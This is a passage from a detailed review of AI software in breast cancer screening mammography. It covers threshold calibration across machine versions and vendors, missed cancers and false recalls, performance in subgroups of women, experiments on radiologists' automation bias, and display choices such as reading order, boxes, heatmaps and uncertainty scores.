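Kheiron then set one threshold for each version of the machine software, 0.2712 before the upgrade and 0.4319 after it. This reduced the recall rate in the test data to 13.0%, still more than twice the first reader's 5.4%. Mia would have flagged 277 of the 303 screen-detected cancers, compared with 261 for the first reader. It would also have flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers. The study covered one product in one region with a mostly White population, and two of its authors worked for Kheiron.

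Later work found the same problem with another product. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's system recalled 10.9% of women screened on the Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% on an older Hologic model. Grampian has since used version 3 of Mia in the routine screening of 10,889 women, with results described in the University of Glasgow's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*. Good results in one period do not guarantee that a threshold will still be right after the next equipment upgrade. The University of Glasgow said a follow-up trial of several AI systems, with 660,000 women across the UK, was due to start in autumn 2025.

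Even after a unit calibrates the threshold locally, the AI may flag too many examinations. The breast screening unit at Derby and Burton in England calibrated its AI product on data from more than 23,000 past cases. It then ran the software silently as a third reader on 9,547 examinations between December 2023 and March 2024. AuntMinnieEurope reports that the AI's recall rate was 13.6%, against 3.2% for the two human readers after consensus. The unit's usual recall rate before consensus is 5% to 5.5%.

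Human readers reviewed the 1,135 examinations that only the AI had flagged. They recalled one woman, and she was healthy. The AI also failed to flag eight of the 91 cancers found during the evaluation, and both readers had picked out seven of those eight. The misses showed no pattern by type of cancer or breast tissue, so a reader who searched only the software's known weak spots could have missed some of them. Health Imaging's *AI 'not safe' to be implemented as a solo reader* says the recall rate was probably high because the software could not compare earlier images.

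The Derby radiologists concluded that the software was not safe for clinical use, but their evidence on missed cancers is weaker than it sounds. The software missed eight of 91 cancers, which is no worse than the first reader's record in Grampian, where 42 of 303 were missed. The radiologists also couldn't count interval cancers, which may take until 2027 to appear because the programme screens every three years. If the software performed like Mia in Grampian, about nine of the 1,135 flagged women would have a cancer diagnosed in that time. The evidence on workload is stronger, since readers would have to review about 120 extra examinations per 1,000 women, perhaps one of which would precede an interval cancer.

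### Too few flags

A system that flags too little attracts less attention because it creates no extra work. Blum and colleagues tested iCAD's ProFound software on 22,673 Swiss examinations from three models of X-ray machine. The median score was 10 on the Siemens machine and 8 on the GE, but only 3 on the Philips. According to an iCAD executive, most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

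With the same threshold for all three machines, the software flagged 23.5% of the Siemens examinations and 5.0% of the Philips ones. It failed to flag 12 of the 33 screen-detected cancers on the Philips machine, compared with four of 82 on the other two. A radiologist at the Philips site would have seen a long run of plausible low scores, and the difference appears only when someone compares the machines.

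Lowering the Philips threshold from 23 to 16 let the AI flag only four of the 12 cancers it had missed. Even this may overstate the benefit, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same examinations on which they tested it. They suggest that programmes may have to stop using AI on some machines.

### Groups of women served worse

An acceptable average can hide poor results for some women. At Johns Hopkins, the AI gave elevated scores to 2.7% of cancer-free women with no earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips, 5.9% of those who had had surgery and 6.2% of those with clips alone. Among examinations with elevated scores, 13.6% of those from women with neither surgery nor clips showed cancer, compared with only about 5% of those from women with either. A reader can see a surgical scar on the image, but needs counts like these to know how much less likely an elevated score is to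 indicate cancer in a woman who has one.

The software's sensitivity was about 90% in all three groups, but the surgery group included only 21 cancers and the clip group 20, so the study could have missed a substantial difference.

Differences by ethnicity are harder for a reader to detect because there is no visible sign, such as a clip, to prompt caution. Among healthy women in the surgery and clip groups, those with elevated scores were less often White than those with lower scores. Ambinder and colleagues could not determine why. None of the studies in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reported performance for ethnic subgroups chosen in advance.

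Kelly and colleagues compared ethnic groups in nearly 116,000 British women and found no systematic disparities, though the software somewhat overestimated suspicion in Asian women. Among the 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, the AI's sensitivity was about five percentage points below the first reader's, but so few of these women had cancer that the true gap could have been anywhere from zero to 16 points.

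### Why a missed cancer is the hardest failure to see

When the software misses a cancer and marks nothing, the reader sees a low score and an unmarked image, as they would for a healthy woman. A false mark at least gives the reader a place to check. In the imaginary programme described earlier, nine of the 9,154 unflagged women had cancer. Nothing in the output distinguished them from the rest, so the reader had to find their cancers without the software's help.

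Accuracy figures can make low scores look safer than they are. In the UCLA study of more than 30,000 examinations, 99.9% of the two-dimensional mammograms with a low score were free of cancer, and the researchers concluded that radiologists can probably trust low scores in annual screening. But the published figures imply that about 99.3% of all the two-dimensional mammograms, whatever their score, were free of cancer. The low-score category still contained 6% of the cancers on two-dimensional mammograms and about 11% of those on tomosynthesis. These missed cancers were mostly small, but a woman in Britain would wait three years for her next screen.

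A low score is even less reassuring once a radiologist has found something suspicious. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* examined tomosynthesis cases that went on to X-ray-guided biopsy. Of those with a low Transpara score, 4.5% were malignant. The paper suggests that a low score could help some women with calcifications avoid a biopsy. If the same rate applied to those women, about one in 22 would have cancer.

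Ambinder and colleagues reviewed 18 interval cancers, diagnosed a median of 239 days after the screen. The software had given eight of the examinations a low score and marked the wrong place in another seven. In the other three it had marked the cancer, but the radiologist had not recalled the woman. These three examinations had intermediate scores, as did those of about a third of the healthy women.

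In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the screening images of 46 interval cancers. They classed 41% as true negatives and 17% as clear misses, so someone has to look at the images again before counting a low score as a software failure.

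## What a wrong AI output does to the reader

A radiologist who would have found a cancer without AI can overlook it when the AI system leaves it unmarked. Ordinary screening can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows what the radiologist would have decided without the software. Researchers have therefore run experiments in which people read mammograms with AI output that is sometimes wrong.

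### Fourteen cancers the software missed

In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues asked 10 readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme to interpret the same 60 mammograms twice while a camera tracked their eyes. Half of the readers had at least 14 years' experience. All 10 read the mammograms first without AI and then, six weeks later, with Lunit's software, which outlined any region that scored 10 or more out of 100.

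The researchers included many AI errors in the test set of 60 examinations. The software had missed the cancer in 14 examinations and flagged harmless tissue in another 14. It was right about the remaining 32, of which 26 contained cancer. The correct answers came from pathology or three years of follow-up.

On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The typical reader therefore found about 10 of the cancers alone and five or six with AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a p value of 0.002 for this fall. If the test compared each reader's results with and without AI, that is about the lowest value possible with ten readers, so probably every one of them found fewer cancers with AI.

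Readers did better with AI even on its 14 false alarms. Their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the typical reader correctly cleared about three of the 14 healthy women alone and five or six with AI. If readers had simply followed the AI's wrong outlines, their specificity should have fallen.

One healthy woman's mammogram suggests a possible reason. Six of the 10 readers marked something on it for recall without AI, but only two did with AI, which outlined three regions and scored them 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Readers who were already worried about a shadow may have been reassured by a score of 35. If so, they were still following the software, but they relied on its low score and ignored its outline.

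The readers may also have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round after working through 60 difficult cases in the first, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. Everyone read without AI first, and no group read the set twice without it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of a second reading. Memory probably doesn't explain the lost cancers, since a reader who remembered one from the first round would be more likely to find it again. Giving half of the readers the AI in the first round would have helped to separate these effects.

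### A shift towards the software's own setting

Three Swedish breast radiologists showed the same combination of lower sensitivity and higher specificity in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024). They read 758 old screening examinations, half of them from women with cancer, first without AI and then six weeks later with Lunit's software. Both times they followed the whole procedure, including double reading and consensus discussion.

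| Who read the 758 examinations | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening radiologists | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| Software alone | 69% | 96% |

In relative terms, the AI lowered sensitivity by 7% and raised specificity by 28%. The mean time for double reading fell by 38%, from 21 to 13 seconds. With the AI, the radiologists found 16 cancers they had missed before but missed 39 they had found before, so they found 23 fewer overall. They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women.

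The first two rows show how much the mix of cases can change reading even without AI. Nobody told the study radiologists that half of the women had cancer, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed and began to flag more cases. The original readers were different people and had information on biopsies and symptoms that the study radiologists lacked, so the share of cancers may not explain the whole gap.

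An earlier study had set the software's threshold to match the specificity of radiologists in ordinary screening. When the study radiologists saw its output, their results moved most of the way back towards that threshold. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues count this as one type of automation bias, in which missed cancers and false alarms change in opposite directions, and distinguish it from overreliance that increases both. A programme that recalls too many healthy women might welcome the shift, but it would need to know which cancers it would miss as a result.

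After seeing the AI output, the two readers changed 168 calls from suspicious to normal and only six from normal to suspicious. About two-thirds of the 168 were correct. Nearly all of the 168 involved findings that the readers had scored 3 on a five-point scale of suspicion. Of the findings scored 4 or 5, one reader dropped two and the other reader dropped five.

In the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, readers wrongly dropped about one in 20 suspicious examinations, whether the sign was architectural distortion or calcifications. They dropped suspected distortions more often overall, but usually because the woman was healthy. These counts don't support the paper's claim that readers were more likely to be misled about subtle signs, such as distortion, than about calcifications. The size of the cancer seems to have mattered more than the type of sign, since the AI-supported readings found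 15 fewer small invasive cancers (up to 15 mm) and only six fewer large ones.

### Suggestions that researchers made up

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to give 50 mammograms a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly from an AI system. The researchers had invented these suggestions to control which ones were wrong, because a real system makes its errors on examinations that may be difficult for people too.

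The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that this served to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

| Radiologists | When the suggestion was correct | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
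| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These falls measure something different from those in Taib and colleagues' experiment, although they look even worse. The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so their accuracy with bad advice was compared with their accuracy with good advice. If a radiologist working alone would have been right 60% of the time, good advice added 20 percentage points and bad advice removed 40. The experiment also counted any wrong category as an error, even choosing 4 instead of 5, although either would normally lead to a biopsy.

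A larger experiment had a similar result. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) collected 2,760 decisions from 92 radiologists, who each read 15 mammograms. The researchers made eight of the 30 suggestions wrong, six of them by a single category. Radiologists had to click a button to see each suggestion, but they still followed incorrect suggestions as well as correct ones.

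### How the output changes the reading

People may search less when the software appears to have searched already. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues attribute overreliance partly to a general tendency to save mental effort. The eye-tracking results from Nottingham are only weakly consistent with this idea. On the cancers that the software missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without, a difference of less than one fixation over a 25-second reading.

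Taib and colleagues also found that fixations were shorter with AI (0.54 seconds) than without it (0.56 seconds). Their abstract reports this result for the false alarms, but AuntMinnie reports it for the missed cancers. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers describing a "more superficial review" of false prompts, which agrees with the abstract. Gaze did not change when the AI output was correct.

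Pesapane concludes from these results that the visual search itself narrowed. Average differences of a fiftieth of a second and less than one fixation are weak evidence for that. Averages can hide a single important glance, but the readers' eye movements changed far less than their decisions did.

Radiologists can search less of the breast with AI and still read more accurately. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), 12 radiologists read 150 screening examinations, half of them with cancer. Their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast area with AI and 11.1% without it. With AI, they also looked at the lesions for longer (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4), and their AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Total reading time hardly changed.

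Hall (2025) reports that the software in that experiment was Transpara 2.1 and that the researchers did not load the set with the software's errors. A reader who spends more time on marked regions and less elsewhere will do well when the cancer is inside a mark, but could miss a cancer that the software has left unmarked.

In a pilot study of chest X-rays, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, readers took longer to read the images with CAD marks on the screen but reached the lesions sooner.

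Readers can also examine an image properly, reach the right answer and then abandon it. Psychologists call the influence of a number or verdict on someone's judgement "anchoring". Pesapane led an experiment on this with six radiologists and 200 mammograms, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. His team secretly shifted 30% of the AI recommendations by one category, making them wrong but still plausible.

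When the radiologists saw the altered advice before deciding, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36%). When they read the images first and saw the advice afterwards, they moved from a correct answer towards the wrong advice in 61 of 180 (34%). They had already interpreted the images correctly in those 61 cases, so too little searching can't explain the errors, and a method that only makes people search for longer wouldn't address them.

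The third mechanism is borrowed confidence, in which a reader becomes more certain without having seen anything new. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they changed their assessments after seeing AI output. When they changed the BI-RADS category, their reasons were mixed, and some said the software had shown them a finding they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

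This matters most when the reader has little evidence to go on. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues review older research on computer-aided detection, in which software helped radiologists find easy cancers but made them miss more of the difficult ones. The researchers attributed this to radiologists relying on the software when they were unsure. The Swedish readers also changed their minds mostly about findings they had scored 3. The cancers that AI systems miss tend to be small, and readers are likely to be unsure about many of them too.

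### Whether experience protects

Experience seems to protect readers better against wrong marks than against missing ones. Dratsch and colleagues measured how far radiologists followed AI suggestions that were too high. The average bias score was 4.0 for inexperienced radiologists, 2.4 for moderately experienced ones and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar result for nine readers who looked at brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall. Where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable when they could not see the mark, but only seven of 30 when they could. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

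Experienced readers have seen many harmless shapes and can recognise one that the AI has outlined by mistake, but when the AI fails to mark a cancer, they have no outlined shape to assess. The readers in the Nottingham experiment had a median of 14 years' experience and still missed nearly half of the cancers they had found when reading alone. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna, points out this contrast in an editorial on the experiment. Hall quotes her warning that even experienced radiologists who are used to good AI performance may overlook a change in it after a software update.

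The experiment had no group of beginners, so it can't show whether they would have lost even more. Pesapane's team did compare levels of experience. When wrong advice came first, the least experienced radiologists followed it in 41.7% of decisions (25 of 60) and the most experienced in 30.0% (18 of 60). But each group had only two people, so one unusually trusting radiologist could account for the difference.

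In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, Dratsch said he had expected the AI to influence less experienced readers but was surprised that it also influenced very experienced ones. The very experienced readers averaged more than 15 years in practice, yet they chose the right category less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

Limiting AI to senior readers would also have a drawback. In *AI-supported approaches for mammography single and double reading* (Brancato, Magni and colleagues, 2025), AI support raised sensitivity, particularly for the radiologists who performed worse. The readers who gain most from correct output may therefore also be the most easily misled by wrong output. Clauser asks for special care with residents and young radiologists, who are still learning to read while they use the software.

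### What this would cost a programme

Applying the Nottingham percentages to the imaginary programme from the earlier sections converts them into numbers of cancers. The programme's AI system misses nine of the 60 cancers among 10,000 women, which is close to the share that Lunit's software missed in the Korean study.

One reader working alone would find 71% of those nine cancers, or about 6.4. With the AI output on the screen, the same reader would find 39%, or about 3.5. The programme would therefore miss about three cancers per 10,000 women that the reader would have found without the AI. A reader in England who interprets 4,000 examinations a year would miss about one such cancer a year.

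The next table shows how much double reading reduces the loss, assuming that the two readers err independently and that the consensus discussion keeps every cancer either reader flags.

| Arrangement | Of the nine cancers, found | Lost because of the AI output |
|---|---|---|
| One reader, no AI | 6.4 | – |
| One reader, with AI | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Two readers, no AI | 8.2 | – |
| Two readers, one with AI | 7.4 | 0.8 |
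| Two readers, both with AI | 5.7 | 2.6 |

A second reader removes most of the loss if they haven't seen the AI output, but hardly any of it if they have. The real figures would be less favourable, because two readers tend to miss the same difficult cancers.

Readers also find some cancers only because the AI marked them. To make up for the loss with a single reader, the AI would have to help that reader find about three more of the 51 cancers it flags. Results from studies of the net effect conflict on whether this happens. Per 60 cancers, the Swedish radiologists found 3.6 fewer with AI, while the 12 radiologists in the study by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues found 3.3 more. The latter group's gain in sensitivity, from 81.7% to 87.2%, could have been due to chance (P = .06).

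The results may differ partly because the two groups of radiologists had different specificities without AI. The Swedish radiologists' was only 67%, so they were flagging far more women than the software would at its setting, and they flagged fewer after seeing its output. The other group started at 89%, so they had less room to become stricter and fewer cancers to miss by doing so.

The MASAI trial provides the best evidence on the net effect because it took place in real screening. According to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), sensitivity was 80.5% with AI-supported screening and 73.8% with ordinary double reading, at the same specificity. AI-supported screening therefore found about four more of every 60 cancers present. That figure accounts for any cancers that readers missed because of automation bias, but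 it doesn't show how many there were. For example, AI support could have led readers to find seven more cancers and miss three others, and the programme would still have reason to try to prevent those three misses.

Taib and colleagues suggest that vendors should choose thresholds that leave fewer cancers unmarked, because readers seem able to dismiss false marks. They add that this should not increase the number of prompts, which went with longer readings: a median of 34 seconds for examinations with four or more prompts, compared with 25 seconds for those with none. (Examinations with many prompts may also have been harder to read.)

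For any given model, these two aims conflict. In the earlier example, lowering the threshold flagged three more of the 60 cancers but also 795 more healthy women. If a reader then found those three cancers as often as without AI, the programme would find about one more cancer in exchange for the extra marks.

### Why the loss could be smaller or larger

The estimate of three cancers uses percentages from a test set that is very different from screening. Cancer was present in 40 of the 60 Nottingham examinations, and the AI output was wrong in 28 of the 60. In the imaginary programme, the AI is wrong in about 8% of examinations, nearly all of them false alarms. The difference is even greater for negative output, which was wrong in 14 of 20 test-set examinations, compared with nine of 9,154 in the programme.

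Part of this difference probably makes the estimate too high. Readers flag more cases when a set contains many cancers, as the Swedish radiologists did, so the unaided figure of 71% may be higher than they would achieve in routine screening. If readers working alone found only half of the nine cancers, and AI cut that number by the same proportion, they would miss two more.

Other differences could make the estimate too low. A reader who sees an AI error in almost every second examination has good reason to become suspicious of the software. The Nottingham readers also had little experience of reading with AI. In real screening, the absence of a mark is nearly always correct, and after months of this a reader may trust it more than they did. In a second editorial on the experiment, Boston radiologists Nooshin Abbasi and Catherine Giess ask for studies of how people's responses change as they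 get used to these tools, AuntMinnie reports.

The experiments with invented suggestions are even harder to apply to screening. Dratsch and colleagues chose which 12 suggestions would be wrong, whereas a real system tends to miss small and faint cancers. A radiologist might reject a false "normal" on an obvious mass but accept one on a faint distortion, so the average effect depends on which examinations the researchers pick. The results show that a suggestion can change a radiologist's answer, but the percentages shouldn't be used in calculations for a real programme.

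The numbers of readers and cases were also small. The Nottingham set had only 14 missed cancers, so each one accounts for seven percentage points of a reader's sensitivity. Even if all 10 readers got worse, they were reading the same 14 cancers, and a different 14 might have produced a fall of 15 points or 45. The set also came from one company's software and included only six healthy women whom the AI had correctly left unflagged.

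## Order of reading, display and explanations as safeguards

A department can decide when readers see its AI system's output, how the output is displayed and whether it stays on record. Experts give firm advice on all three, but the experiments behind that advice are mostly small, and several of the most useful ones used chest X-rays, or X-rays of dogs, instead of mammograms.

### Reading first or seeing both at once

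Lunit's US instructions call for a first read without the software's output, while Transpara's leave the order open. The case for reading without it first is that readers search the whole image before the absence of a mark can lead them to skip part of it.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two orders. They divided 19 veterinary radiologists into two groups and asked each to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI output together with the image. The other eight had to enter their own answers before they could reveal the AI output, and could then change their answers.

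The researchers looked separately at findings on which experts seldom disagree. When the AI was wrong about one of these, radiologists who saw its output at once were right 62% of the time, compared with 66% for those who read the image first. When the AI was correct, the figures were 96% and 94%. The AI was correct far more often than it was wrong, so reading first brought no overall gain. Across all findings, accuracy was 91% for those who saw the output at once and 90% for those who read first, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

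For screening, the software's most important error is failing to flag a lesion. Radiologists who saw the output immediately missed 27% of the unflagged lesions, and those who first read the images without it missed 25%. The standard errors were four and seven percentage points, so the experiment gives no real evidence that reading first helps radiologists catch lesions the software misses.

Radiologists who read the images before seeing the AI output revised only 5% of the answers that conflicted with it. Reading first therefore seems to have worked partly by making them ignore the AI, including when it was right. In a screening programme, this would reduce automation bias somewhat but increase under-reliance, and readers would miss some of the cancers that only the software had found.

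In Pesapane's experiment with deliberately altered advice, breast radiologists followed the advice more readily than the veterinary radiologists did, and the order of reading made almost no difference. The results may have differed from those of the veterinary study because breast radiologists could follow the advice by moving one category along a scale, while veterinary radiologists had to reverse a yes-or-no answer.

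The effect on reading time is also uncertain. Both veterinary groups spent an average of about 190 seconds on each image. In *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment*, a review of studies on lung nodules in CT scans, reading took less time when radiologists saw the AI output from the start and more time when they opened it after reading the scan themselves. In the two reviewed studies that compared these orders, sensitivity was about two percentage points higher when the AI came second. Screening readers work much faster than either group, with a median of 25 seconds per examination in Norway. Five extra seconds per examination would add only about five and a half hours to a year of 4,000 readings, but would make the median reading a fifth longer.

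Reading first may also protect the radiologist in court. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment in which mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. They were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI result, than if the radiologist had read it before and after seeing the result. AJMC (2026), a US managed-care journal, points out that nobody knows whether reading twice would help if the AI had also missed the bleed.

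### Writing the first opinion down

AuntMinnieEurope reports that Pesapane's team recommends that readers document their opinion before they see the AI output, though this recommendation is expert opinion. The veterinary study can't separate the effect of reading first from the effect of recording an answer, because the two always went together.

The best argument for recording a reader's first opinion is that the programme can then send an examination to consensus if the reader was suspicious either before or after opening the AI output. Without that record, if a reader suspects a small distortion and drops the suspicion after seeing a low score, the examination looks like any other normal one. Sending these additional examinations to consensus means more discussions, nearly all of them about healthy women.

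Committing to an answer may also make people defend it. Fogliato and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people find it hard to reverse a decision and regret a reversal more, even when it improves the result. Only two of the 65 radiologists surveyed in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* agreed that they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression.

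Radiologists also dislike extra steps. One interviewed for *Radiologists’ Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening* said they would stop using a system that needed too many clicks. Norwegian readers already enter a score for each breast, so a programme like theirs could save that score before showing the AI output, without adding a form.

Some designers have tried to slow readers down in other ways, such as delaying the AI output or showing it only on request. Fogliato and colleagues report that these methods reduced reliance on AI in earlier experiments but took more time. Most participants in that research were not experts. In a study by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, radiologists had to click to see each suggestion but still followed wrong ones.

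### When a mark appears

The veterinary study also shows how strongly a threshold can affect a reader. The software showed radiologists a percentage for every finding and added a red triangle if the percentage was 60 or more. The table compares findings just below the threshold with those just above it.

| When radiologists saw the AI output | Findings they reported at 55–59% | Findings they reported at 60–65% |
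|---|---|---|
| Together with the image | 20% | 48% |
| After their own answer | 25% | 40% |

The second group made nearly all its decisions before any triangle appeared, so its rise of 15 percentage points was mostly due to the images. The first group's rise was 28 points, and the triangle probably accounts for most of the 13-point difference, even though the percentages beside the findings had barely changed.

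A programme that sets a threshold therefore also decides which findings its readers will take seriously. Taib and colleagues want thresholds that leave fewer cancers unmarked. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* argues for fewer false marks, to avoid distracting readers. In that study, human arbitrators overruled the AI on some women who later turned out to have cancer. The software had marked the right place in around half of these cases.

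Both proposals are researchers' interpretations of their results, and neither team tested its proposal by having people read the same examinations at two thresholds. The second paper also suggests showing a confidence value for each marked region. The veterinary results are a reason to doubt that this would help much, because those radiologists had a number for every finding and still responded to the triangle.

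### Boxes and permanent records

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested two changes to the display. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer.

The first session had no AI. In the other three, the radiologists believed they were testing different AI programs, but the researchers had made up all the results. Each X-ray carried the word "Normal" or "Abnormal", and the experimenter also read the result aloud. The results were wrong for 12 patients, four with cancer who were labelled "Normal" and eight without cancer who were labelled "Abnormal".

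In one session the researchers said they would delete the AI results, and in two they said they would keep them in the patient's file. In one of those two sessions, a box also outlined the suspicious region whenever the AI result was "Abnormal". The researchers left out one radiologist who had doubted the cover story, so the figures below come from five people.

| Session | Cancers missed when the AI said "Normal" | Healthy patients sent for CT when the AI said "Abnormal" |
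|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong AI results increased missed cancers and false alarms in every AI session, although the increase in false alarms with a box fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). Adding a box reduced missed cancers (p = 0.04) but did not clearly reduce false alarms (p = 0.19). Deleting the results reduced false alarms (p = 0.03) but did not clearly change missed cancers (p = 0.13).

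These differences involve very few decisions. Five radiologists reading four cancers made 20 decisions, so the box prevented about two or three misses. Deletion prevented about two false alarms in 40 decisions.

The effect of the box is also odd, because the four missed cancers never had one: the software drew a box only when it called an X-ray abnormal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images saved the radiologists effort, which they could then spend on the images without a box. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same 90 X-rays for the fourth time, so practice could account for some or all of the improvement.

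The researchers suggest that deletion has an effect because radiologists hesitate to contradict an AI result if a record will show it. They have some reason to hesitate. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that mock jurors blamed a radiologist more when the AI had found the abnormality that the radiologist missed. When both had missed it, half of the jurors sided with the patient, but only a third did if they knew how often the AI's negative results were wrong.

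*Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep AI findings permanently with the images. A screening programme has good reason to do the same, because without the stored output it can't later check whether the software marked a cancer that the readers missed. Two fewer false alarms in a small experiment don't justify losing that evidence. Keeping the software's error rates on file beside its results would probably help the radiologist's legal position more than discarding the results would.

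### Whether explanations help

Explanations are supposed to help a reader tell good advice from bad. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes an experiment in which 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. Some saw a "local" explanation, a box around the area that had led to the diagnosis, and others saw a "global" one, similar images from earlier patients.

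When the AI's advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with similar images. When it was wrong, they were right only 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with similar images, and the researchers found no evidence of a real difference. Boxes also led physicians to agree with the AI more quickly, whether or not it was right.

The physicians in this experiment looked at each X-ray before the advice appeared, but gave a diagnosis only afterwards. Looking first clearly didn't fully protect them from bad advice. The experiment can't show how much harm the advice did, because nobody measured how well the same physicians diagnosed without it.

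A trial led by Sarah Jabbour at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations help clinicians when an AI model is biased. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 572 hospital clinicians assessed written cases, with chest X-rays, of patients who had acute respiratory failure. They were right 73% of the time without AI and 61.7% of the time with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Adding an image-based explanation raised accuracy to 63.9%, a gain that was not statistically significant.

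Pesapane's experiment, published in *European Radiology* in 2026, had a much better result. When the altered advice came first, the six breast radiologists followed it in 65 of 180 cases without heatmaps and 32 with them. When it came after their own reading, they moved towards it in 61 cases without heatmaps and 31 with them. The least experienced radiologists benefited most, and their rate fell from 41.7% to 20.0% when the advice came first. Pesapane warned that "a confident algorithm can also make an error more persuasive", referring to the advice itself, but the heatmaps appeared to make errors less persuasive.

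This result calls for caution for two reasons. First, the session with heatmaps came last, as the session with boxes did in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, so the radiologists had already read the same mammograms twice. Second, the researchers had altered the AI's recommendations. If the heatmaps still came from the unaltered model, a radiologist might have seen a strong warning beside an unusually pale heatmap and become suspicious. A real error would give no such clue, because the same faulty calculation would produce both the score and the map.

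The size of the effect is also less certain than the raw counts suggest. After statistical adjustment, heatmaps cut the odds of following wrong advice by 44%. Cutting the odds by that much would lower the original rate of 36% (65 of 180 cases) to about 24%, but the team counted 18%.

Bernstein and colleagues compared a box with the label "Abnormal" alone, which doesn't show a radiologist where to look. The RSNA experiment compared a box with another explanation, a set of similar images. A box could easily be better than a label alone and no better than similar images, so the two studies' seemingly opposite results don't necessarily conflict.

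A box helps people use correct advice, and Bernstein's radiologists found more cancers with boxes when the sham AI was right. When the software marks something wrongly, a box shows the reader where to check, although neither experiment clearly showed that this reduced errors. When the software misses a cancer, it draws no box. Readers in Taib and colleagues' experiment had outlines throughout, but their sensitivity still fell sharply on cancers without one. Departments should therefore want software that shows locations, but shouldn't rely on the locations to stop readers missing cancers that the software has missed.

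### Showing how sure the software is

A display could also warn readers when the software's answer is unreliable. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch study by Sarah Verboom and colleagues that used 41,469 past screening examinations. Their model gave each examination a suspicion score and a separate measure of uncertainty. They chose the thresholds using data from half of the women and tested them on the other half.

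The model was uncertain about 61.9% of examinations, which two radiologists would have read as usual. The model alone would have classified the other 38%. The recall rate would have been 23.6 per 1,000 examinations, compared with 23.9 for ordinary double reading, and the detection rate would have been 6.6 per 1,000, compared with 6.7. The model ranked examinations much better when it was certain (AUC 0.96) than when it was not (AUC 0.87).

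Entropy, calculated from the average score of the most suspicious region, was the best uncertainty measure. It is highest when a probability is near 50% and falls as the probability approaches 0 or 100%. A measure like this can identify borderline examinations, but it will class a cancer as "certain" if the model gives it a probability near 0. The strategy would have missed one cancer that screening had found, in a 52-year-old woman with calcifications. The first radiologist had also called her examination normal, and only the second had detected the cancer.

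Verboom's Dutch study tested a way of dividing the work, as did an earlier proposal, *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022). No radiologist in Verboom's study saw the uncertainty measure while reading, so the results can't show how people would react to it. A radiologist who sees "certain" beside a low score might search even less than usual.

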